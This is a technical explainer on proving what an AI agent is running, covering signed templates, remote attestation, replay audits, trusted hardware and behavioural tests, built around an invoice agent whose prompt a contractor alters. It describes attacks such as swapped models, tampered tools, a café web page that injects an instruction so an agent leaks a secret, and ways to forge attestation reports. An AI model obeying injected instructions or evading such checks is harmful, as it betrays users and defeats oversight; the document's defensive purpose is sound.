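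Read-only storage cannot protect text stored elsewhere, such as the web page that AIR's test skill relied on. The company can save an approved copy of such a page and block the agent from fetching the original. If the template includes the tax rules, the invoice agents don't need web access to look them up.

Remote tools are harder to check because the agent has to contact them to do its work. Molecule AI plans to have tool authors sign each tool's name, description and input fields. Its platform would store a digest of each definition and refuse to connect if the definition had changed since the last verified session. This would move part of the check from launch to each new connection. However, a tool that was malicious at the first session would pass the check at every later one.

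### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

A common plugin format could have made some of these checks standard. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Google joined as a maintainer the same day. The format bundles skills and MCP server settings so that one plugin works in many agents.

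The Agent Plugins specification requires no digest, signature or pin. It does require agent programs to reject any path that leads outside the plugin's folder, remote servers to use an encrypted connection, and plugins to contain no passwords. These rules prevent certain kinds of misuse, but a plugin that someone has altered after review can still follow all of them.

The version field is optional, and the standard doesn't tie it to the plugin's contents, so two plugins with different contents can both be version 1.2.0. Adding a digest as a new main field doesn't help, because agent programs must report unknown fields and then ignore them. A vendor can define a digest in its own extension section, but other vendors' programs will skip it.

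Each plugin with a local server gets a data folder that the server can write to, and the agent program must preserve this folder when the plugin updates. The specification suggests using it for installed packages and generated code. If a malicious version of the tax-checking plugin leaves altered code there, a clean update will not remove it, and the digest of the plugin's own files will still match the approved one. A company therefore has to check or delete the data folder as well.

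To keep the service running, the standard also requires the agent program to continue with a plugin's other servers if one fails to start. This makes sense for most tools, but if the failed server looks for duplicate invoices, the agents may go on paying without that check. The invoice company's launch program should therefore have a list of components that an agent cannot start without.

Agent Plugins deliberately leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each agent program. There is a reasonable case for this, since vendors could agree on a small format quickly, and a digest field would not have prevented Plugin4Shell in programs that never checked what they loaded. But a company then has to ask each vendor what its program checks.

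Copilot lets administrators install or block particular plugins, restrict staff to approved marketplaces and allow MCP servers by address, command or name. These controls reduce the number of suppliers a company has to trust. But an address or a name stays the same when someone replaces the code behind it, so the company still needs its own digests to detect that change.

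## Reporting to another organisation what an agent is running

The launch check can satisfy the invoice company, but a supplier dealing with agent 117 cannot see it. The supplier sees only the agent's signature and certificate, which stay valid even if the contractor rewrites the prompt or swaps the model.

Remote attestation adds a signed report of the agent's configuration, which a verifier checks before the supplier acts on the request.

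### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general architecture for remote attestation in January 2023 as RFC 9334. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, as the document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues is titled, names the roles involved.

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
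| Attester | Produces the report | The machine that runs agent 117 |
| Verifier | Compares the report with reference values and signs a result | A checking service that the supplier trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The supplier's agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce honest reports | Often the maker of the machine's processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved values | The invoice company |

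One organisation can take several roles. For example, a supplier could run its own verifier. But it matters who the endorser is, because a valid signature shows only which key signed the report. If only the invoice company's engineers vouch for that key, the supplier has to trust them, even though one of them may have altered the agent.

The attester needs a reporting program that is isolated from the agent, so that the agent cannot forge a report about itself. Asking the agent for its system prompt would be unreliable, because a language model may misquote its prompt, and a tampered prompt could include an instruction to recite the approved text.

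The report can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, agent 117's machine sends its report to the verifier, gets a signed result and shows that result to any supplier. In the background-check model, the supplier receives the report and forwards it to the verifier. If agent 117 contacts 40 suppliers a day, the verifier could do one check instead of 40 under the passport model, and the suppliers don't see the details of the configuration. However, each supplier then relies on a result that may be hours old.

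### One exchange, step by step

Suppose agent 117 finds that the company has paid an invoice twice and asks the supplier's agent for a €6,000 refund. An altered agent could ask for refunds that the company isn't owed, so the supplier uses a background check:

1. Agent 117 sends the refund request, signed with its private key, and its certificate. The supplier's software checks both.
2. The supplier's software replies with a nonce, a random value that it has not used before.
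3. The reporting program on agent 117's machine hashes the prompt, tools and other components that the agent has loaded. It adds the nonce, the agent's public key and a digest of the refund request, then signs the report with its own key.
4. The supplier's software forwards the report to the verifier, which confirms that the endorser vouches for the reporting key and that the nonce is the one the supplier sent.
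5. The verifier compares the digests with the reference values for version 13, including 4fa2d6b1 for the prompt and 6b8fd203 for the root. It checks agent 117's own settings, such as its spending limit, against the signed rule.
6. The verifier returns a signed result. The supplier's software then applies its own policy, which might allow automatic refunds of up to €10,000 to agents that pass and send all other requests to a person.

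If the contractor had changed "must" to "may" in the prompt, the prompt's digest would be e90b37c8 and the verifier would report a mismatch. A mismatch could also occur because the verifier had not yet received the reference values for a new version, so the supplier could hold the refund and call the invoice company.

A pass shows that agent 117 matches the configuration the invoice company approved, but the supplier may not consider that configuration good enough. If the supplier wants to know that a person reviews refund requests, it can ask to see the part of the configuration that covers this, with a proof from the company's hash tree.

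### What the report needs to contain

A report on an agent needs to include more than software versions, because someone can change the prompt without changing the program that runs the agent.

| Claim in the report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Template name, version and root digest | The verifier doesn't know which approved values to use |
| Digest of each component | A mismatch doesn't show which part changed |
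| Settings that vary by agent | Someone can raise agent 117's spending limit unnoticed |
| The agent's public key | An altered agent can present an honest agent's report |
| Digest of the request | Someone can attach the report to a different request |
| The supplier's nonce | An attacker can reuse an old report |
| Time of measurement | A new signature can cover old digests |
| Version of the reporting program | The verifier may accept reports from a version with a known flaw |

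The public key ties the report to the agent that made the request. Suppose the contractor controls agent 117 but not agent 118. When the supplier's challenge arrives, he passes it to agent 118's machine, which returns an accurate report. The report contains agent 118's public key, but the refund request carries agent 117's signature, so the supplier's software rejects it.

This protection fails if the contractor can copy agent 118's private key into his altered agent, so the machine should create the key and never release it. The reporting program also has to confirm that the agent it measured is the one using that key. Otherwise, it could sign a report that pairs an unaltered agent's digests with an altered agent's key.

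### Preventing the reuse of old reports

An attacker could save an accurate report, alter the agent, and keep sending the saved report. The nonce, a new value sent with each challenge, prevents this because the old report contains the wrong value. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, requires at least 64 bits of randomness, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. An attacker with a million saved reports would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance that one of them matched a new challenge. The value must also be unpredictable, or the attacker could collect reports with the right values before altering the agent.

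Nonces require an extra message, and the verifier or supplier has to store each one. A signed timestamp avoids this, but it needs a clock that the attacker cannot set, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no such clock. A server can instead send everyone the same identifier and replace it every few minutes. The verifier then stores one or two current identifiers instead of a nonce for each of the 200 agents, but an attacker can reuse a report until the identifier changes.

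A fresh signature can still cover old information. If agent 117 starts at nine in the morning and the reporting program hashes its prompt and permissions only then, the program could sign those same digests with a new nonce at three in the afternoon. An operator can change the tools and permissions of Anthropic's hosted agents during a session, so the signed report could miss a change made after nine. The program should hash the configuration again for every challenge.

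The gap between checking and use remains, but the supplier can shorten it by asking for a new report before each large refund.

### A common format and the drafts for agents

A supplier with 300 customers cannot write separate reporting software for each one. The IETF published a common format, the Entity Attestation Token, as a proposed standard in April 2025. It is a signed list of named claims, written either as a JSON Web Token, which many login systems already use, or in a more compact binary form. The verifier can use the same format for its result.

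The standard's simplest example contains a nonce, a serial number, a manufacturer, and the name and version of the software. None of these would change if the contractor edited a prompt. A company can add its own claims, but the standard doesn't require any claims, and software normally has to ignore those it doesn't understand. So the invoice company could accurately report the digest of an altered prompt, and a supplier's software could ignore it and accept the agent.

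To avoid this, Lundblade and colleagues provide for profiles, which specify the claims and cryptographic methods for a particular use. The standard leaves it to each implementer to protect the signing key, and some may rely only on simple software defences. A supplier should therefore ask how a customer protects its key, even if the tokens are in the right format.

No finished IETF profile for AI agents seems to exist yet. People have submitted several Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them:

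- Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes claims about a model's parameters, its training data and the data it may use. The February version leaves prompts and tools for later and had an expiry date of 27 August.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, deals with platforms where many agents share one login identifier. This July draft adds an attested identifier for each agent, along with its platform, model and runtime environment.
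- Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, describes how to link signed records of an agent's actions to a report about the machine it runs on. The sixth revision appeared on 31 August.

Messous's proposal would be of limited use to the invoice company. It covers the hosted model's parameters, which the company cannot hash, but not the prompt, which the contractor would edit. McGuinness's draft would let a supplier distinguish agent 117 from agent 118 even if they shared a login identifier. But the contractor could rewrite the prompt without changing the platform, model or runtime.

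An earlier draft, IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, proposed claims about what an agent can do, but it has expired. In April 2026, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed work on more general formats, including one for digests of software components and another for sending reference values to verifiers. The invoice company could probably use these for its manifest, but it would have to agree with its suppliers on names for the prompt and tool digests.

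### The Agent Trust Infrastructure study

Nguyen and Husain measured how much configuration checks add to identity checks. They simulated eight organisations with five agents each. Most attacks took place inside one organisation, and the rest between two. They tested 14 attacks, each in five wordings on five models with three repeats, for 75 trials per attack. Five AI models then judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

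| Attack | Stopped before configuration checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

Swapping the model shows most clearly why a certificate is not enough. Models often refused to follow a tampered tool or prompt because the instructions looked harmful. But when the researchers replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the new model did the work, so nothing in its behaviour stopped the attack.

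The tampered-tool result is weaker than it looks. The 19-point improvement is no larger than some of the study's random swings, which the researchers put at 10 to 25 points. The check reached 100% because it applies a fixed rule, but that rule compares only the tool's module and function name. A function rewritten under the same name would probably pass, whereas a digest of the tool's code would reveal the change.

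We can learn little from the study about whether a supplier could detect an altered agent 117, because the simulation ran in one process and produced no signed reports. It checked the configuration of the first agent that a request reached, but not the configurations of agents further along in other organisations. The researchers released software for sending signed reports but didn't use it to produce these results, and a compromised host could falsify those reports anyway.

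Part of the table is inferred. The researchers ran the altered-prompt trials only with either no defences or configuration checks, so they assumed that identity checks would leave the 27% unchanged. That seems reasonable, since changing a prompt doesn't affect a key. This attack also had 67 usable trials without defences instead of 75.

The five models tested included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer models could refuse more or fewer of the attacks. That would change the table's first column of percentages more than its second, because the configuration checks run before the model does. Four of the five judges were also models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

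The checks did little to disrupt normal work. Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with every defence on and 91% without any. All the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, but that figure excludes the time taken to hash the prompt.

### Certificates that cover an agent's tools

An ordinary certificate stays valid when an agent gains a new tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that lists the model's provider, name and version and contains a digest computed from every tool's identifier, version, code and permissions. When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current tool list and refuses if the result differs from the digest in the certificate. An agent that acquires a web browser therefore needs a new certificate before it can gain access.

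For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only the public description, not the code. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so it remains valid even if the contractor uses the prompt to tell agent 117 to trust bank details sent by email. The invoice company could fix this by adding the root digest of its template.

The check also depends on an accurate tool list. A compromised host could submit the approved list while the agent uses other tools. Routing tool calls through a gateway can help, because this reveals which tools the agent actually uses, but only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

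Zhou tested the design on a group of five agents that used Claude models. The design detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a swapped model and an altered log. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.3%. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so a determined outsider might find attacks that the design misses.

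In the swapped-model test, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent ran Claude Haiku 4.5, and comparing the names revealed the swap. A dishonest host could evade this check by reporting the approved name. In another test, the agent appeared to use the right model but returned text the attacker had chosen, and only running the declared model again exposed the substitution.

Hardware can sign a report of what a machine loaded, but many companies reach their models through a provider that offers no such report. The alternatives are to replay recorded inputs or to produce a cryptographic proof of the computation. Their costs vary greatly:

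| Method | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with a tool digest | 0.005 milliseconds to hash ten tools | About 0.1 milliseconds |
| The same certificate with some fields hidden | 15 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Replay of a recorded input | One more run of the model | Less than 0.1 milliseconds |
| Proof that two answers are similar | 174 to 750 milliseconds | 1.3 milliseconds |
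| Proof of the model's full computation | About 120 seconds | About 10 milliseconds |

Zhou took the last row from another system's published design and measured the others on a laptop. Hiding fields lets the invoice company prove that it uses an approved model without showing a supplier its complete list of tools.

### Replaying recorded inputs

An auditor can check agent 117 by replay, running a recorded input through the declared model with the same settings and comparing the new answer with the recorded one. Replay can also reveal an altered prompt, but only if the auditor uses the approved prompt, because the altered prompt would reproduce the altered answer.

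The recorded input must be genuine, or a dishonest agent could make one up that makes its answer look right. Zhou therefore has both the sender and the receiver sign a digest of each message. The auditor also needs access to the same version of the model that the agent used, which the provider may have withdrawn.

Language models often give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to make them most consistent. Zhou tested nine models, scoring pairs of answers by the share of character positions at which they match. Compared with their own earlier answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114, only a little below Kimi K2.5's score against itself. Similar answers can score low, because one extra word near the beginning shifts every character after it. These models are no longer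 the newest, so a company would have to test the ones it uses.

A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. Zhou tried four measures of similarity, and the best one compared the words the answers shared. Even at its best threshold, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions added up to about 41%.

Using more inputs helps if the auditor judges them together. Suppose an honest model fails 20% of single comparisons. If the auditor runs ten comparisons and requires all of them to pass, the honest model will fail the audit 89% of the time. The auditor should instead compare the number of failures, or the average score, with what is normal for that model.

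Zhou also tested replay on three open models retrained to contain hidden harmful behaviour. With ten inputs, replay detected an average of 99.1% of the substitutions. However, the retrained models answered even ordinary questions very differently from the originals, with an average score of 0.057. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might produce a model that is harder to detect.

Suppose the altered model gives a detectably different answer on a fraction *p* of tasks. The chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* pass, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that:

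*p* ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

After 50 passes the limit is about 9%, and after 200 it is 2.3%. These limits give little assurance if the attacker changes only a few valuable payments. If the altered model misdirects one invoice in 1,000, then 200 random replays have only an 18% chance of including one. The company should therefore replay every unusually large payment as well as a random sample.

Replay finds a problem only after the agent has acted, unless the company holds the payment until the comparison is complete. Checking every answer would also roughly double the cost of running the model.

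When agents pass work to one another, replay must cover every agent. Suppose one agent matches invoices to orders and agent 117 then schedules the payments. A successful replay of agent 117 shows that it handled its input correctly, but that input may have come from an altered matching agent. Zhou recommends using consistent models in the middle of such chains, or adding another check, such as a person's approval, after a model that cannot be replayed reliably.

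### Proving the computation

Replay requires the auditor to see the agent's inputs and answers, which may contain customers' bank details. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the recorded and replayed answers are similar enough without revealing either. Zhou's proof takes 174 milliseconds to produce for answers of 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for answers of 4,096.

The proof is fast because it covers only the comparison between the original answer and the replayed one. It does not show that the declared model produced the replayed answer. A dishonest host could present one altered answer as both the original and the replay and get a valid proof. The auditor therefore needs an independent service to do the replay.

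A proof of the model's full computation would remove the need to trust that service. Zhou puts the time at about 120 seconds per proof for a model with seven billion parameters, based on the system in *Binding Agent ID*. At that rate, if agent 117 calls its model 20 times to process an invoice and each call needs a proof, producing the proofs one after another would take 40 minutes. But Nguyen and Husain describe the proofs in *Binding Agent ID* as covering the agent's program, which could leave out a model that runs on a provider's servers, so a company should check what such a proof covers before relying on it.

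## Using hardware to make the report trustworthy

A signed report is only as reliable as the program that writes it. If the contractor has administrator rights on the machine that runs agent 117, he can rewrite the agent's prompt and change the reporting program so that it always gives the approved digest, 4fa2d6b1. The report still contains the supplier's nonce and a valid signature, so the verifier passes it.

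Hardware can keep the measurements and the signing key out of an administrator's reach. Measured boot records which software a machine started, and a trusted execution environment also protects that software while it runs.

### Measured boot

When a computer starts, the firmware stored on its motherboard loads the operating system, which then loads everything else. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before running it and adds the digest to a protected register, usually in a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

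No program can write a value of its choice into this register. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the value already there:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts. The digests in this example are again invented and shortened:

| Step | Measurement | Register afterwards |
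|---|---|---|
| The machine restarts | None | 00000000 |
| Built-in code hashes the firmware | 3ac91f07 | 81d2e6b4 |
| The firmware hashes the operating system | c05b77e2 | 2f9047ad |
| The operating system hashes the reporting program | 6e18d3f9 | b7740c5e |

The chip signs the final value, b7740c5e. The verifier receives the signed value and the three measurements, repeats the calculation, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

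Suppose the contractor replaces the operating system. The genuine firmware hashes the replacement before running it and gets 94ee02bd, so the register becomes d3361fa8. The altered operating system can then submit the approved measurement for the reporting program, 6e18d3f9, but the register becomes 0a5cb917. To make it b7740c5e, the contractor would need a measurement *x* such that H(d3361fa8 || *x*) = b7740c5e. With full-length SHA-256 digests, finding one would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

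Nothing measures the built-in code that starts the chain, so the manufacturer has to put it where an attacker cannot rewrite it. The TPM also has to be genuine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a software imitation of a TPM among its tools. The imitation is fine for testing the format of a report, but an administrator could make it sign anything.

Measured boot records programs only as they load, so if the contractor later changes the reporting program in memory, the register stays the same. On a rented machine, someone at the cloud provider could make that change from outside the customer's operating system.

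### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment protects a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Phones use one to protect fingerprint checks, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). In the cloud, it usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The hypervisor, the provider's program that runs many virtual machines on one computer, cannot read that memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

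The hardware measures the virtual machine's initial contents before it starts. It can later sign a report containing that measurement, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The report also has a field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with data such as the supplier's nonce.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory, so the provider could still read or change the model's weights on an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and some other GPUs have a confidential mode that prevents this. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report, which covers its identity, firmware and mode, and sets up an encrypted connection before sending the GPU the weights.

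This isolation does not control what the software inside sends out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent running in a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. A user gave the agent a made-up secret and asked it not to send the secret to external services. When the user later asked for a café's opening hours, the café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent did so. This prompt injection did not change the agent's configuration, so an accurate report would still have passed the check.

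### Including the prompt, tools and weights

A company can attest a virtual machine correctly and still miss an altered agent inside it. Suppose the invoice company's virtual machine contains a loader, a program that fetches the template from a store and starts the agent. The processor measures the loader before the prompt arrives, so if the contractor edits the prompt in the store, the measurement stays the same and the supplier accepts the report. The report shows only that an approved loader is running, and this loader will accept any configuration.

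To find out whether a report has this flaw, the company can change one word in a test agent's prompt and request a new report. If only the nonce and time differ, the report does not cover the prompt. There are several ways to fix this:

| Method | What a pass shows | What a new prompt requires |
|---|---|---|
| Put the approved digests in the measured image, and have the loader reject anything else | The agent loaded the version built into that image | A new image and a new reference value for it |
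| Have the loader hash the template and add the root digest to the report | Which version the agent loaded | A new reference value for the template |
| Build the signers' public keys into the image, and have the loader accept only signed templates | Authorised people signed whatever version is running | A new signature |

The second method suits the invoice company's prompt and tools because they change often. The third needs the version counter and expiry dates from the launch check, because the verifier cannot determine whether the agent loaded version 13 or an older signed version. Every method must include the loader in the measurement. Otherwise, an altered loader could report the approved digest, 6b8fd203, while running something else.

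Shiina and colleagues use the first method for their model. Model files are large, so the system downloads them separately, but the attested container image contains the expected revision and a digest for each file. At startup, a loader checks the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) against these digests. vLLM, the program that runs the model, can load the files only after they match. Another check stops vLLM from starting unless the GPU passes attestation and is in confidential mode.

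The attestation also covers the startup commands and the folders that each container may use, so an operator cannot start the approved image with a different command. A prompt inside the image would have the same protection, but a prompt that the agent fetched later would need its own check.

Even with the right program and model, an agent may use the wrong data. In Shiina and colleagues' system, a ledger records everything an agent sends out about a user. A dishonest provider could run two copies of the approved ledger program, record disclosures in one and show users the other. Both copies would pass attestation because they run the same code. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own key inside the protected environment, and users check that the agent writes to the ledger that holds the key they expect. The invoice company has a similar problem with purchase orders, so its measured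 configuration should include the database's public key as well as its address.

### Omega

Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and reports on everything that shapes their behaviour. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed it with three levels of privilege, and the processor prevents programs at a lower level from changing the memory of those above:

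- A small monitor at the top contains a virtual TPM, which records the software that starts after it.
- In the middle, a platform manages the GPU and storage, while an orchestrator starts the agents and checks their actions against a policy.
- The agents and the service that runs the model are at the bottom, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own measurements.

The processor measures the monitor, and the virtual TPM then measures the firmware and the platform. Omega compares each measurement with a reference value and halts startup if one doesn't match. When someone first uses an agent, Omega fetches the code, model, policy and any extra weights from a registry and hashes them.

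Hashing a large model for every request would be very slow. Omega therefore stores these digests in protected memory and, for each request, hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. It then combines the new digests with the stored ones in a single report. Bodea and colleagues call this method differential attestation.

| Part | Average time to attest | When Omega does it |
|---|---|---|
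| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | When a user first connects |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | At first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | At first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

Attesting everything each time would take 25.7 seconds per request, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the new parts alone.

Omega also starts an agent in about a tenth of a second because its virtual machine is already running, while a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start. Omega uses about a tenth as much memory as separate machines do.

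Agents took an average of 7% longer per step than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter because they share one operating system. Neither figure includes time spent on measurement.

These figures come from an unfinished prototype that did not separate the privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the measured startup. They estimate that the separation would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. Measuring the startup should mainly delay the start of the virtual machine, so the figures are probably close to those of a complete system. The figures do not show whether the isolation would withstand an attack.

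The researchers also used an automated prover to check the reporting protocol's design. The prover confirmed that a report passes only if a genuine Omega system computed the result, provided the hardware's own reports are sound.

In the researchers' tests, the policies blocked all five kinds of prompt injection, although for one kind they relied on the user to refuse a payment. The researchers wrote a policy for each attack, so a company that doesn't anticipate an attack should expect worse results. They did not test poisoned tool descriptions, which Omega is supposed to stop by measuring the tools.

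### Sharing measurements across a fleet

Reusing measurements saves a lot of computing time when a fleet is made from one template. Suppose each of the 200 invoice agents ran in its own confidential virtual machine and measured its own copy of everything. At Omega's speeds, that would take 200 × 25.5 = 5,100 seconds (85 minutes) of computing time, although the machines could work at the same time.

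If the agents shared one virtual machine, the company could measure the platform, model and agent once, but it would still have to measure each agent's customer name and spending limit separately. If that takes about as long as measuring a request, the total is 25.5 + 200 × 0.2 = 65.5 seconds. After an update that changed only the prompt, Omega would not have to hash the model again.

When agents share an orchestrator, an attacker who breaks into it can reach all of them. Splitting the fleet across four machines, with 50 agents on each, would limit one break-in to a quarter of the fleet. The measurements would then take 4 × 25.5 + 40 = 142 seconds, but the added protection seems well worth an extra minute or so.

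A stored digest is useful only while the agent keeps using the copy that the system measured. Omega keeps the loaded model in protected memory. If a simpler system reloaded the weights from an ordinary disk after a crash and reused the old digest, it could report the approved model while running a different one.

### Physical attacks

The security of a hardware report depends on the processor's signing key, and in 2025 researchers showed they could extract such keys from Intel processors. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October, another attack, TEE.fail, did the same on servers with newer DDR5 memory. All three required physical access to the server to attach a device to its memory.

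Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, report that they also needed control of the operating system. But their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. With it, they could sign any report they liked about unprotected software. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

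After subverting the processor's report, the researchers ran work on an unprotected GPU while presenting a genuine NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. An attacker could use the same method to copy the private key that agent 117 uses to prove its name.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD did fix a different physical attack in December 2025, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fix as an extra precaution. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so servers in use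 today will probably remain vulnerable to TEE.fail.

The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that criminals had used TEE.fail. The danger depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the invoice agents run in a large cloud provider's data centre, the contractor probably cannot touch the server. But if the company runs them on its own premises, it could forge reports about its own agents without the supplier being able to tell.

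Chuang and colleagues report that, in response, users of trusted execution environments seem to be moving towards requiring proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud, and that some accept only particular processors whose location they know. This should help the supplier, but it requires trusting the cloud provider's physical security, even though many people adopt this hardware to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

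### Software attacks and firmware updates

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as a cloud provider does, can read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports. This is more serious for AMD's claims than TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from this kind of attacker.

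AMD released fixes for its affected server processors in November and December 2025 and published details in April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest security version that a verifier should accept for each processor family, including the 9004 series, which Bodea and colleagues used to test Omega. A verifier that doesn't enforce these minimums could accept a forged report from an unpatched machine.

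The supplier cannot inspect the processor, so it has to rely on the chip maker to find and fix such flaws. In an earlier case, AMD disclosed that a local administrator could compromise confidential virtual machines by loading malicious microcode (the processor's low-level instructions). Again, the attestation report can show whether a machine has the fix. But if the chip maker's signing system were compromised, the supplier would have no independent way to identify a genuine processor.

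A firmware update, like a new template version, can make a verifier reject honest agents. If the cloud provider updates the firmware of the invoice company's virtual machines, every supplier with only the old reference value will refuse all 200 agents. The company should get the new value from the provider before the update, and verifiers should accept both values during the changeover.

For the processor's own firmware, a minimum version works better than an exact match, because later versions pass automatically. Raising the minimum still blocks machines that have not had the update. These refusals are correct, but they can still stop payments, so the company should find out which machines lack the update before the verifier enforces the new minimum.

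### Models behind an API

The invoice company reaches its model through a provider's API, and hardware on the company's side cannot measure a model that runs elsewhere. A confidential virtual machine could show which prompt agent 117 sent, which tools it offered and which model name it requested, but not which model produced the response or what code a remote tool ran.

Some providers are starting to offer protected inference. Shiina and colleagues cite a Microsoft service and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. These services mainly aim to keep customers' prompts private, so the invoice company should check whether the report identifies the exact model files or only the software that loads them. If it covers only the software, the company faces the loader problem again on the provider's machine.

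Otherwise, the company can accept the provider's word, replay recorded inputs, or run an open model on its own confidential GPU.

### Who can justify the cost

The measured slowdown is small enough for many businesses. If an invoice takes a minute to process in an ordinary virtual machine, Omega's 7% slowdown adds about four seconds. If it takes a minute in a container, Omega's 36% slowdown adds about 22 seconds. Proving a model's full computation would take far longer. Shiina and colleagues report a slowdown of only 0.44%, but that covers just the recording of what agents disclose. Their baseline already ran on confidential hardware, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the hardware itself.

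The larger expense is likely to be the work around the hardware. Someone has to maintain reference values for firmware, images and templates, and respond when an update breaks a check. A company that gives up a hosted model also has to run its own GPUs, and the open model it uses instead may perform worse. None of these studies measured these costs.

The case for using this hardware is strongest for a platform that runs many agents for different customers, because it can share the measurements and its customers have good reason not to trust the operator. A bank that already runs open models on its own GPUs could probably justify confidential mode too. The invoice company could start by running its agent program, prompt and tools in a confidential virtual machine while keeping its hosted model. Even if the contractor had administrator rights on the host, falsifying reports would be much harder,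 though a swapped model could still go unnoticed.

A company that only needs to check its own agents could begin with measured boot, since many servers already have a TPM. If those agents only do low-risk tasks, such as booking meeting rooms, even measured boot may not be worth the effort.

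## Testing an agent whose configuration cannot be inspected

Many agents come with no signed report. A supplier that deals with agent 117 may only be able to send it messages and read its answers, and an auditor may have no better access. The invoice company is in a similar position with its hosted model. All of them can still test behaviour, either by comparing the agent's answers with those of a trusted copy or by looking for things the agent should not do.

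### Comparing two sets of answers

An unaltered agent can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester sends the same questions many times to both the copy and an agent with the approved configuration. The tester then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution, meaning that both agents have the same probability of giving each answer. Unlike replay, this test doesn't require any records from the copy.

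Suppose an auditor asks each agent 100 times what it would do if a supplier emailed new bank details. The trusted copy proposes a phone call to the supplier in 90 answers, and the deployed agent does so in 75. To test whether chance could explain the gap, a program shuffles all 200 answers, splits them into two groups of 100 and measures the gap between the groups, repeating this thousands of times. A gap of 15 or more appears in only about 1% of shuffles, so the two agents probably differ. If the auditor decided beforehand to raise an alarm whenever this share is below 5%, the test will raise a false alarm for about 5% of unaltered agents.

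A test may miss a real difference because it used too few answers. The chance of detecting one, called the test's power, depends on the number of answers and the size of the change.

The supplier also needs a reference to compare the agent's answers with, and it has no copy of the invoice template. It could use answers saved on a day when it had good reason to trust the agent. But if the contractor had already edited the template, the saved answers would come from the altered agent, which would then pass every later test.

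The trusted copy and the agent being tested should answer under the same conditions. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, memory, outside data and tools as well as its model. If the trusted copy starts with an empty memory and agent 117 has six months of notes about suppliers, their answers may differ even though nobody has tampered with either.

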